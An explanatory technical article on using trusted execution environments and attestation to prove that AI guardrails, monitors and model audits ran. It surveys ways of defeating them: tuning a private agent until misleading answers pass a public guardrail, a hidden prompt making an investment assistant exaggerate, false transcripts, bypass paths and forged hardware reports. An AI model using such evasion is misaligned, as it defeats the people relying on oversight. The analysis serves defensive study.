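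A supplier's signature on a hash shows who issued it, but not what the code does. Publishing the source code helps only if people can connect it to the hash, and ordinary software builds often make this impossible. Compiling the same source twice can produce two different files, because the compiler may include the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the source and get the same measurement. Cohere says it builds the software in its virtual machines this way. If its published source did not match the measurement, a single outsider could expose the mismatch by repeating the build.

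A supplier could still put a customer at risk by quietly making a special release for that customer. A transparency log makes such a release much harder to hide, though it does not prevent one. The log is a public list of releases that the supplier can add to but cannot remove entries from without detection. If verifiers accept only releases on the list, the supplier has to publish the hash of a bad release before using it.

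Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, which presents the original 2024 design, Apple promises to log the measurements of all code on these servers. It must publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or when an update becomes available, whichever is sooner. The user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log, so it would not send requests to a server running an unlogged version.

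This is much stronger than a written privacy policy, but Apple fills nearly every role in the original design. It makes the chips, runs the servers, supplies the reference values and writes the software that checks them on the phone. Outsiders can examine the log and the published software, but they cannot rebuild all of the software because Apple promised source code only for some security-critical parts. A release may also be in use for weeks before outsiders can inspect it.

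In June 2026 Apple began to spread this trust across several companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, using Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's key would not be enough to forge the evidence. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware it uses. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google collaborated on open-source host software, so outsiders can inspect the layer beneath the virtual machines. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

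For the first release of its Private AI Compute service, Google relied on an outside auditor to validate the design and left further attestation for later. Users then have to trust the auditor's judgement and cannot check which software is handling a particular request. Auditors can still examine things that a hash cannot cover, such as the people and procedures that provisioning depends on alongside code. Apple (2026), for example, published an Ernst & Young examination of its controls for provisioning PCC.

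A matching hash also doesn't mean the code is free of flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a security researcher received $150,000 for finding a flaw in PCC.

### What happens after loading

A load-time measurement describes the code as it was when it started, and a new nonce does not update it. If an attacker later took over the monitor through a bug, the hardware would still sign the original measurement. AI software is particularly exposed because much of it uses languages such as Python that can load or generate code while running.

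Apple tries to prevent the problem by giving its original PCC servers no remote shell and blocking any code outside the signed and measured release. This approach suits a service with one fixed task better than an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

Spina and colleagues prefer to keep checking the host after start-up, a period they call the "attestation gap". They ask for three layers of evidence: that the hardware and firmware are genuine, that the loaded software is the intended software, and that it is still behaving as expected. For the third layer, the host collects new evidence every 60 seconds by default. It hashes parts of the kernel that intruders often alter, compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list, and looks for unexpected programs and network connections. The relying party stops trusting the host if any required layer fails, while a smaller oddity in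 a program's behaviour may only raise an alert.

For AI systems, the draft requires the host to measure a guardrail's configuration files, such as its filter rules and system prompts. Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take too long to hash at start-up, so the host checks them as it decrypts them, using a form of encryption that detects any change to the file.

Sending all the raw evidence to the relying party every minute would be impractical, and it could expose private data. A component inside or next to the TEE therefore compares the evidence with the reference values and releases only a signed verdict. Another component, the publisher, sends the verdicts out. Because an attacker might control the publisher, the draft adds three safeguards:

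- Each verdict has a number higher than the last, so the publisher cannot replay an old one.
- The relying party treats silence as failure. The recommended limit is twice the reporting interval, or two minutes by default.
- The verdicts also go into a public log, where anyone can compare them with what the publisher sent.

These checks provide weaker evidence than the load-time measurement in one respect, because hardware takes that measurement while software inside the confidential virtual machine does most of the later checking. An intruder who controls the kernel may be able to falsify the results of any checker that depends on it. The draft allows the component that reaches the verdict to run at a higher privilege level than the kernel, which would make this harder, but does not require it.

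The draft also lists attacks that continuous checking misses. It will not detect an intruder who stays within the program's normal behaviour, or one who hides stolen data in permitted traffic. It also misses attacks that change only data. If someone exploited a bug to reset the monitor's running total, every hash of the monitor's code would still be correct.

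## What does an attested guardrail prove about an agent?

Suppose the hardware works as its manufacturer intends, so nobody can extract the attestation key or alter an enclave from outside. The print shop's owner rents a suitable cloud server, runs the seller's monitor in an enclave there and sends a valid attestation report with each order. The seller then has good evidence that the genuine monitor ran and returned the verdict in the report. The seller still has to find out how reliable the monitor is and whether its input covered everything the agent did.

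### A public guardrail around a private agent

Developers often want to keep an agent's design secret, especially its system prompt, the standing instructions they write for the model. Users then have to take the developer's word about safety. Jin and colleagues give the example of an invented company, ALICE, that advertises its investment assistant's answers as fact-checked. But the fact checker is off, and ALICE uses the hidden system prompt to instruct the assistant to praise the company's stock and exaggerate projections.

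Proof-of-Guardrail splits the software into a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail and its settings, and a private agent. The enclave loads the wrapper first, so the measurement covers the wrapper but not the agent, which the wrapper loads afterwards. The agent can reach a language model only through a local server inside the wrapper, and this server applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. Users can compute the expected measurement from the public code and check a report against it without seeing the agent.

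Jin and colleagues built this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on platforms such as Telegram. OpenClaw ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave and used GPT-5.1 as its model. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which picks out factual claims in an answer and checks them by web search.

Verification caught all 210 tampering attempts. This confirms that the implementation works, although the cryptography made that result almost certain in advance. The tests did not include attempts to fool or bypass the guardrail.

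The enclave made everything slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Response in the factuality test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. Producing an attestation report took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. Most chatbot users would put up with that. The server's price is a bigger drawback. It costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave has to hold a whole Linux kernel and its supporting software in memory. Over a 30-day month that comes to about $138 instead of $7.50, which is a lot for a shop that spends at most $1,000 on paper.

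### How much a "passed" verdict is worth

Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe cases in the safety test. The other 46% would pass, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. Of the cases the guardrail marked unsafe, 41% were safe.

Of the cases the guardrail marked safe, 13% were unsafe. The published figures imply that about 23% of all test cases were unsafe, so a pass reduced the chance that a case was unsafe from about 23% to 13%. Attestation doesn't lower this error rate. It only assures the user that the guardrail ran. Loki did better at catching false answers, flagging 81% of them, but it also flagged 39% of the correct ones.

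Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof that a response is safe. A user who sees a "guardrail attested" badge could easily miss the difference.

The difference matters less for the paper seller's budget rule, since a program can add up orders without error. The rule about the price list is harder because a message could give the prices away without quoting any of them, for example by telling a rival that its offer is a tenth too high. Zhao lists such rules about meaning among the things that an audit cannot settle, even with complete records.

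### Fooling the guardrail or interfering with it

A guardrail's error rates are measured on ordinary test cases, and a dishonest developer can get past it more often than those rates suggest. The guardrail has to be public, because otherwise users could not connect the attested measurement to any particular code. But the developer can then study it privately and adjust the agent until misleading answers get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent adjusted in this way, which still presents valid proofs with its false advice.

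They suggest that users accept only guardrails that the research community regards as best practice, judged by shared benchmarks and deliberate attacks. This would help, but a widely used guardrail also gives many developers a reason to look for its weak points.

The seller could instead hide the monitor's rules from the owner. The shop's owner would then be giving its business records to a program it could not fully read, and would want to know that the program wasn't copying them to the seller. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which uses enclaves in a similar way to test a company's model without showing the company the test questions, proposes that both sides approve the code before it runs, and that any hidden portion may call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The owner could still learn a lot about the secret rules by watching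 which orders the monitor refuses.

The private agent is also a risk because it runs inside the enclave next to the guardrail and nobody outside knows what it contains. To keep it from exploiting a flaw in the wrapper, Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the private part to prompts, which are text and cannot run by themselves. That would work for ALICE, whose secret is a set of instructions, but not for a developer whose secret is the agent's code. The wrapper's own tools must also be safe, since a prompt can still tell the model how to use them.

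The Telegram demonstration guarantees less than the general design because its signed data includes the agent's response but not the user's question. A valid report for "Yes, that is a sensible investment" would not show which investment the user had asked about.

### Calls that leave the enclave

Neither GPT-5.1 nor Llama Guard 3 ran inside the enclave. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard and received its verdict through OpenRouter, an outside service that gives access to many models. The measurement therefore covers the code that requested the verdict but not the model that produced it. If OpenRouter had substituted a cheaper model, the attestation report would have looked the same.

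The wrapper can at least check the service's certificate, so the operator cannot substitute an impostor, and the public code shows which services the wrapper calls. Jin and colleagues leave each user to decide whether to trust those services.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that outside services are honest and only the host lies. It describes two ways to show that a model's reply came from the named provider and that the host did not change it. The first is to send requests through a small attested program, a TEE proxy, which records the exchange but also sees its contents. The second is a "web proof", in which the host and a separate notary jointly carry out the encrypted connection to the provider, so that neither can complete it alone. Only the host can read the traffic, and the notary signs a commitment to it. The host can later reveal selected parts,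 which anyone can check against the notary's signature.

In their measurements, the proxy increased the time for a message by up to about 20%. The first message with a web proof took roughly 15% to 80% longer than a direct call. By the 32nd message it took two to eight times as long, because each request resends the growing conversation. These delays hardly matter for an agent that trades occasionally, since their demonstration took 5.8 seconds per decision with web proofs and 4.2 seconds with the proxy.

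These methods authenticate the exchanges the host chooses to present. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the host can still hold back results, pick favorable ones or reuse an old proof.

### If the owner gives the monitor a false transcript

Even a perfect monitor is of little use without source integrity, because it can check only the data it receives. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes the same gap in a system that lets one agent prove to another that a secret number is below a limit. The proof applies to whatever number the agent entered, which may not be the one in the company's records.

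Suppose in March the shop's agent orders $900 of paper from the seller and $700 from a rival, and sends the rival the price list. The owner writes a transcript that contains only the first order and gives it to the monitor in the enclave. The monitor counts $900 in orders, finds no message that mentions prices and returns "passed". The hardware signs a report that includes the seller's nonce and a hash of the transcript and verdict.

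The seller checks the signature, measurement, nonce and hash, and all are correct. The seller now knows that the genuine monitor returned "passed" for this transcript. But the agent broke both rules, and the owner hid the violations without tampering with the monitor.

Running the agent inside the enclave, as Jin and colleagues do, is an improvement because the owner can no longer invent a transcript for that agent. The wrapper sees what the agent asks for and receives. But much of what the agent receives comes from outside the enclave. If it reads suppliers' emails from a folder on the office computer, the owner can edit them first, and the monitor will accurately record the false emails that the agent received.

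Bicakci considers a version of this in public grants, called "input silencing", where an agency gives the model a filtered copy of an application. The attested record includes a hash of the original file, so an applicant who kept the file can show that the agency evaluated something else. An auditor can also repeat the cleaning step to see whether it removed anything it shouldn't have. The agency logs and cleans the file before it enters the TEE, so the defence depends on a logging system outside the TEE. It also depends on the applicant having a copy of the file, whereas the paper seller has copies only of its own orders.

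Gopalakrishna proposes that the operator of the original records either run the proving program next to them, so that the agent never handles the data, or sign the data before the agent gets it. In the shop's case, the bank could sign a statement of card payments, or the monitor could fetch the statement over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The seller could then believe the total for that card, as long as it trusted the bank. If the owner had a second card, the seller would have to know about it and would need a statement for it too.

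The price list has no such record, because nobody outside the shop keeps a full account of what the owner tells a rival.

### Actions that bypass the check

The seller wants coverage known in computer security as "complete mediation", which means that every access to a protected object must pass through the authorization that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the term to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Complete mediation holds only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses this authorization.

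It is easy to overlook one of the routes by which an AI agent can act. Many guardrails inspect the agent's tool calls, but *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors placed there detect only the actions an agent declares. If the agent asks to run a script and the script sends an email, the monitor may detect only the request to run the script.

*Governed MCP* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls in the operating system's kernel, shows how far off an estimate of coverage can be. Its first version claimed to mediate all 123 paths from the agent to the system. A later count on a running machine found 59 paths, of which 43 went through a check, and the author withdrew the earlier claim. Mediation was still complete for two groups of paths, including the tool calls themselves.

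An enclave can reduce the number of routes an agent has to the outside world. In Jin and colleagues' system, the start-up script isolates the network before it launches the agent, and the measurement covers that script. A user who has read the script can therefore check how the agent reaches the outside world, which an ordinary server doesn't let them do.

The enclave has no effect on anything outside it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed standard for approving high-risk actions, separates two requirements that are easy to confuse. The first is that the system rejects every invalid permission it receives, which depends on its rules. The second is that every path to the action requires a permission, which depends on the whole deployment. An agent might get around the check through another tool, an administrative interface or a separate password. The shop's owner could use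 any of these, or a telephone. Figuera notes that a lack of receipts from outside services is also ambiguous, because the agent may have done nothing or may have acted somewhere that issues no receipts.

The recipient of an action is best placed to block the paths that bypass the monitor. The seller can refuse any order without a valid attested verdict, as Gopalakrishna recommends for any action under such a policy, so that every order it accepts has been through the monitor. If the bank applied the same rule to the shop's card, every payment on that card would also go through the monitor. Nobody is in a position to enforce such a rule on the owner's conversations with rivals.

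In Zhao's method for auditing claims about agents, a claim about all of an agent's actions is "supported" only if an independent record captured every action and each one obeyed the rule. If there is no such record and no known violation, the claim is "undecidable". The seller could have support for the claim that every order they accepted passed the monitor, but the claim that the price list never left the shop would remain undecidable, however many valid reports the owner sent.

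### Attesting the model's test results

Proof-of-Guardrail concerns one response at a time. A developer can also use attestation to show how a model performed in a safety test and that users are getting the same model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, do this in three steps:

1. If the model is too large, a TEE makes a compressed copy and signs a statement that it came from the original.
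2. The model's owner and an auditor each send encrypted material to a TEE, the owner the model and the auditor the test. The TEE runs the test, signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result in a transparency log.
3. When users later talk to the model, a TEE loads it only if its hash matches the audited one. It signs each reply together with the prompt and the score.

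The auditor never gets the model, and the owner never sees the test questions, so it cannot train the model on them.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable server without one and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the comparable server and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the server without an enclave divided by that of the GPU. The researchers expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to bring the overhead down to about five times.

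The first step is weak because an owner can audit the compressed copy and offer users the original. The signature shows only that the copy was made from the original, and the two may behave differently. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51% and the uncompressed one 59%, although some other settings also differed.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to more of a model's history. The framework can sign statements about how a dataset was prepared, how a model was trained, fine-tuned, compressed or tested, and how it was used in a conversation. Each statement links hashes of the inputs, the operation and the outputs. A verifier can chain these statements to learn, for example, that a reply came from a model fine-tuned on a particular dataset.

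Training data is often too large for the TEE's memory and has to stay on a disk that the operator controls. The TEE must therefore hash each record as it reads it, but training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary hash chain would give a different result each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead, so the order doesn't matter. In a toy version, three records have the hashes 5, 7 and 11, and the TEE divides their product, 385, by 101 and keeps the remainder, 82. If the operator swaps the second record for one with hash 8, the remainder is 36. The TEE also includes each record's position in its hash, to stop the operator from supplying one genuine record in place of another.

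They tested the framework on an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100. Fine-tuning took at most a little over 2% longer. A single reply from the eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the TEE had to hash the whole model first. A session of 50 prompts took about 13% longer, since the hashing time was spread across the session. The calls to Llama Guard lacked a signed record of this kind, which identifies the model that produced an answer.

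Attested test results measure average behaviour under the auditor's conditions, but ALICE could still give a model with an excellent score the same dishonest system prompt. A guardrail would at least check the resulting answer. A guardrail is also easier to adopt, as Jin and colleagues argue, because a developer can change the agent without repeating a full audit.

Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, ran the most realistic trial so far. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an enclave with an H100 on Google's cloud and tested it on unpublished questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. A 2024 pilot with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had used only five questions and GPT-2, a small public model. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements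 and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

The trial fell short of its design in several ways. Some of the code that ran the model remained proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also cannot exactly reproduce the operating system builds. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing.

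## What can an operator with software control alone break?

Evidence from an attested monitor is only as trustworthy as the TEE it runs in. Someone who controls a server's operating system or hypervisor can attack the TEE without opening the case. If the print shop rents its confidential virtual machine, the owner would need help from someone inside the cloud company to do this. But the owner could instead buy a server with a suitable AMD or Intel processor and install a hypervisor on it. The chip would be genuine in both cases, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show whose building the chip is in.

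### Why the host can watch

A TEE keeps its data secret from the host but depends on the host for almost everything else. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for virtual machines, the hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs, which physical memory it gets, how fast it can send and receive data, and when it receives interrupts, which make a processor stop its current work to handle something else. A cloud company needs these powers to share one server among many customers, but they also let it observe how a virtual machine behaves, even if it can't decrypt the data inside.

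Suppose the monitor keeps a list of the shop's suppliers, with the names from A to M on one page of memory and those from N to Z on the next. A page is a block of memory, usually four kilobytes, that the operating system allocates as a unit. An operator who can see which page the monitor has just used can tell which half of the alphabet the supplier's name is in. Puddu notes in a doctoral thesis on privileged attackers that an operating system can detect which page was used through the processor's ordinary interface for managing memory. The host and the virtual machine also share caches, small fast memories inside the processor, which can reveal accesses in units of 64 bytes.

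AMD's memory encryption leaks information because the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If the monitor wrote every verdict to one fixed address, a host that could read the ciphertext might learn to tell "refused" from "passed". AMD's latest server chips have an option called ciphertext hiding that closes this leak.

AMD and Intel otherwise exclude most side channels from their threat models, the lists of attacks that each company commits to resisting. The paper seller can tolerate some side-channel leaks, but it would be in much more trouble if the operator could extract a signing key, make the monitor compute the wrong answer, or forge the attestation report. Researchers have done all three with software alone.

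### How SGX lost its attestation keys

Intel's SGX enclaves had the same problems earlier. In 2015 Yuanzhong Xu, Weidong Cui and Marcus Peinado described "controlled-channel attacks", in which a malicious operating system tracked which memory pages a protected program used. They reconstructed text documents and the outlines of images from a single run. The attacks broke only secrecy, and Intel responded that developers should write programs whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

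Foreshadow, published in August 2018, did far more damage to relying parties. Jo Van Bulck and colleagues found that a flaw in speculative execution, in which a processor starts work that may turn out not to be needed, let them read enclave memory. They could also read the memory of Intel's own enclave for signing attestation reports, and with the key from that enclave they could sign reports for programs that had never run in SGX. Intel's signature scheme at the time hid which machine had signed, to protect users' privacy, so one stolen key cast doubt on other machines' reports too.

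Plundervolt (2019) broke correct execution. Privileged software could lower the processor's voltage until an enclave made arithmetic errors, and those errors could reveal cryptographic keys or corrupt the enclave's memory. Intel released updates that disabled the voltage interface. In 2020 SGAxe extracted attestation keys again, this time from fully updated machines that Intel's attestation service still accepted.

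After such a flaw, Intel carries out a TCB recovery. The TCB, or trusted computing base, is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Intel first issues new microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. An updated processor derives new secrets that depend on its new version number and uses them to obtain a fresh attestation key. Intel then marks the old version as out of date so that relying parties can reject it. The recovery protects them only once Intel has changed the mark and the verifier acts on it. According to the timeline for 2022 on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX machines kept their "trusted" status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

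Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX. SGX's record still matters to people who rely on TDX, because TDX has used an SGX enclave to sign its attestation reports.

### Secrets that still leak

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) traced the memory accesses of unmodified TDX virtual machines using only software on the host. They tested three generations of Intel Xeon server processors, from Sapphire Rapids to Granite Rapids, and all three leaked. They recovered a secret key from a standard test program for cache attacks and reconstructed what users had typed to a language model. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of the text in a large table, and the pattern of lookups identifies the pieces. The tokenizer runs on the main processor, so a confidential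 GPU doesn't prevent this leak.

The paper seller has little to fear from leaked prompts, since the owner wrote most of them. An auditor who wants to test a company's model on secret questions has more to fear, because if the company controls the host, it may be able to read the questions as they enter the TEE and train its next model on them.

Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), which considers whether the same research affects AMD products, classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues showed that this is practical for the tokenizer by building a version for Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens whose lookups all look alike from outside, with an acceptable loss of speed. Whoever writes the monitor therefore has to close the leak, and a relying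 party has to read the monitor's code to check that they did.

AMD has given almost the same answer several times. Its bulletins *SNPeek* and *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, which respond to two other research projects, both place the leaks outside SEV-SNP's threat model. PowerHooK is more unusual because it measures power use without physical access to the machine. It extracts parts of encryption keys from the readings that the processor makes available to software. AMD considers this another way to exploit known weaknesses.

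AMD accepted one leak, SKYFALL, as a vulnerability rather than treating it as out of scope. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published the attack in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a malicious hypervisor can use it to read data that a SEV-SNP virtual machine leaves behind in an AMD EPYC server processor. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, although they had modified the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was exposed. *SKYFALL*, the team's own page, reports that the attack also recovers decrypted microcode and protected firmware memory. AMD lists corrected microcode dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers new platform firmware in November.

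A leak like this can let the operator forge verdicts. If the monitor creates its own signing key inside the TEE and includes the public half in its attestation report, an operator who reads the private half can sign any verdict in the monitor's name without the hardware's attestation key.

### Making the monitor compute the wrong answer

An attacker can also corrupt a program inside a TEE without reading its data. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to break SEV-SNP's integrity protection. In Heckler (2024), a malicious hypervisor sends interrupts that change a program's data or the order of its steps. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reports that Heckler works on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

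The most recent attack comes from *StackWarp*, in which Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found that a hypervisor could shift a virtual machine's stack pointer, which tracks where a program stores temporary values and the place to return to after each subroutine. They used this to recover a private key, log in without a valid password and gain administrator rights in two ways. The flaw affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, and exploiting it requires simultaneous multithreading, a common setting that lets two streams of instructions share one core. Theobald (2026), in an announcement from the researchers' institute also titled *StackWarp*, explains that the attacker doesn't need to see any unencrypted data.

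For the seller, this undermines the claim that the check ran unaltered. The hardware would correctly measure the genuine monitor when it loaded. An operator could then try to make the monitor skip the step that refuses an order, just as the researchers made a login program skip its password check, and the attestation report would still look normal.

AMD released microcode against StackWarp in July 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10, or "low", under one version of the industry's scoring system and 4.6 under a newer one. The low rating is odd for an attack that researchers say works by "fully breaking integrity". It is partly because the system gives lower scores to flaws that only an administrator can exploit, which makes sense for a company worried about outside intruders but not for the seller, who suspects the administrator.

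### Forged reports from genuine AMD chips

Several attacks published in 2026 make it possible to forge attestation reports on SEV-SNP. The seller has no good way to detect a forged report, because its signature is real.

SEV-SNP relies on a security processor built into the chip. This processor measures each virtual machine, signs its reports and sets up a table that records who owns each page of memory. It reaches main memory through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. Software outside the TEE controls some of that network's settings. An operator who misuses them can misdirect the security processor's reads and writes or give it stale data, and its protections then fail without any error. The ETH Zurich researchers who found these attacks attribute them, on their website XCA, to a gap between interconnects built for performance and the needs of security.

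| Attack | What the operator must control | Processors | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Some Zen 5 products, by AMD's description; AMD also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Accepted as in scope; security advisory |
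| Mior | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and an attached device such as a graphics card | One Zen 5 chip tested; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Security-processor firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde could read and write a victim's memory, forge its attestation reports and switch on debugging while the victim was running. SEV-SNP's own mechanisms detected none of this. A verifier that rejects any report with the debug setting on, as it should, would not have detected the attack either. The attack requires modified start-up firmware, but the owner of a server can replace that firmware, and AMD has never asked customers to trust it.

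Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde removed even that requirement in *BREAKFAST*. Their attack achieved the same results from the hypervisor alone, took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and succeeded every time. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) also reports complete success from the hypervisor, without needing any particular program in the victim's virtual machine. None of these attacks requires special equipment.

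The Mior attack became public in the same week as SKYFALL. XCA's *Mior* (2026) classes it as software-only because the operator needs no physical access to a server that already has a suitable device. The Hacker News reports that Mior's debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding switched on. In another test, the researchers gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. A dishonest shop owner could therefore delete the price-list rule from the monitor and still send the seller a report, signed by AMD's hardware, that carries the genuine monitor's measurement.

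All four attacks concern AMD, but that is only weak evidence that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues set out to examine Intel's safeguards too, but found it infeasible because the mechanism that checks the configuration is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD has published much more of its firmware. XCA's *BreakFAST* leaves open whether Intel and Arm processors have similar flaws. Staleus, at least, doesn't apply to Intel's TDX, which has no separate security processor of this type.

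In November 2026 Intel disclosed a flaw in the software that moves TDX virtual machines from one server to another. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.3 and describes it as a way to bypass authentication by spoofing.

### What a version number can tell the seller

The survey *SoK* (2022) found that a firmware update normally shows up in the attestation report across the TEE designs it compared. On AMD processors, the report contains separate version numbers for several components, and different fixes raise different numbers. Suppose the shop has a server from AMD's EPYC 9005 series, and the owner installed the summer 2025 update but not the November 2025 one. The seller might see the values in the fourth column, which are invented. The minimums come from AMD and are in hexadecimal.

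| Flaw | Component to check | AMD's minimum | The shop's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Microcode | 51 | 51 | Accept |
| Fabricked | SEV-SNP firmware | 5 | 4 | Reject |
| BreakFAST | Security processor's operating system | 2 | 1 | Reject |

A verifier that set a minimum only for microcode would accept this report, and the owner could still forge measurements. The minimums also vary between chips. The minimum for StackWarp is 51 on the standard version of this series and 4E on the denser one. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin on Fabricked, lists an additional "mitigation bit" for the older 7003 series, so a version number alone isn't enough for those chips.

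Sometimes a host has a security fix but can't prove it. After Google researchers found that an attacker might load malicious microcode, AMD corrected the microcode. Some platforms then needed a second firmware update before their attestation reports could confirm the fix.

Giersfeld and colleagues explain that a virtual machine's owner can forbid multithreading when the machine starts, and that the report records this choice. A seller that required this setting would have been safe from StackWarp even on an unpatched machine, though with some loss of speed. The setting wouldn't help against the attacks that forge reports, since the operator could forge the record of it too.

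### Between the fix and the announcement

Researchers usually report a flaw privately to the chip maker, which prepares a fix and gives it to server manufacturers. The manufacturers adapt it to their products, and the operator then decides whether and when to install it. The public and the seller hear about the flaw near the end of this process.

| Attack | First fix released by AMD | Made public | Time between |
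|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | 30 June 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 6½ months |
| Fabricked | 26 November 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 4½ months |
| BreakFAST | 26 November 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 5½ months |
| SKYFALL and Mior | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 | 3 months |

This delay protects customers whose operator is honest, because it gives the operator time to install the fix before criminals learn of the flaw. It does less for a relying party that distrusts the operator. During the delay, an operator who knows about the flaw can exploit it, and the seller doesn't know which versions to reject. The seller may still not know after the flaw is published. AMD added the minimum version numbers for StackWarp to its bulletin on 27 February 2026, six weeks after the attack became public.

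The seller could demand the newest version of everything as soon as AMD releases it. This would shorten the period of risk but also shut out honest hosts whose server maker hasn't delivered the update. AMD shipped the first firmware for BreakFAST in late November for its newest processors and in mid-December for the previous generation, and server makers needed time after that (AMD, 2026). A seller with a handful of customers can perhaps give each a few weeks to update, but a bank with thousands would probably have to accept some machines it knows are out of date.

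The link between AMD's attestation keys and firmware versions also depends on a secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of these keys from Zen 3 EPYC processors (Milan). Anyone with the seed can derive the key for a firmware version the machine isn't running. Requiring a minimum version is then worthless for that chip, and a later update doesn't invalidate the stolen seed.

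### Reports signed before the flaw was known

The seller accepted reports from the shop throughout 2025. In January 2026 it learned that machines with older microcode had been vulnerable to StackWarp. The flaw existed before it was announced, so every earlier report from an unpatched machine is weaker evidence than it seemed. Those reports aren't evidence of cheating, because most operators never attacked anything.

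To find the doubtful reports, the seller needs the original reports with their version numbers, but many systems keep only the verifier's yes or no. The seller should also keep its own record of when each report arrived. Someone who extracts an attestation key in March can sign a new report that appears to date from January, but can't add it to the seller's record of what arrived in January.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) deals with certificates that people rely on for a long time, such as an attested statement that software passed an audit. When someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer revokes the affected version, and certificates issued under it no longer verify. Someone must then repeat the computation on an updated machine to get a new certificate. If the software has a reproducible build, repeating the computation gives the same measurement, and copies already in use need not be replaced.

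This works for a safety test of a model, because an auditor can run the test again. The paper seller's reports are harder to replace. The seller could have an updated machine rerun the monitor on March's transcripts, but only if the owner kept them, and the owner has had time to edit them since. A hash of each transcript, stored by the seller in March, would reveal such edits. Even so, nobody can check afterward whether the monitor blocked the orders it should have.

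### Patches against new flaws

Defenders of TEEs reply that researchers find most of these flaws before criminals do, and that vendors then fix them. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), which proposes using TEEs to show that published results came from the stated code and data, takes this view. It accepts that unknown flaws must remain, but argues that exploiting a TEE takes privileged or physical access that is hard to get in practice.

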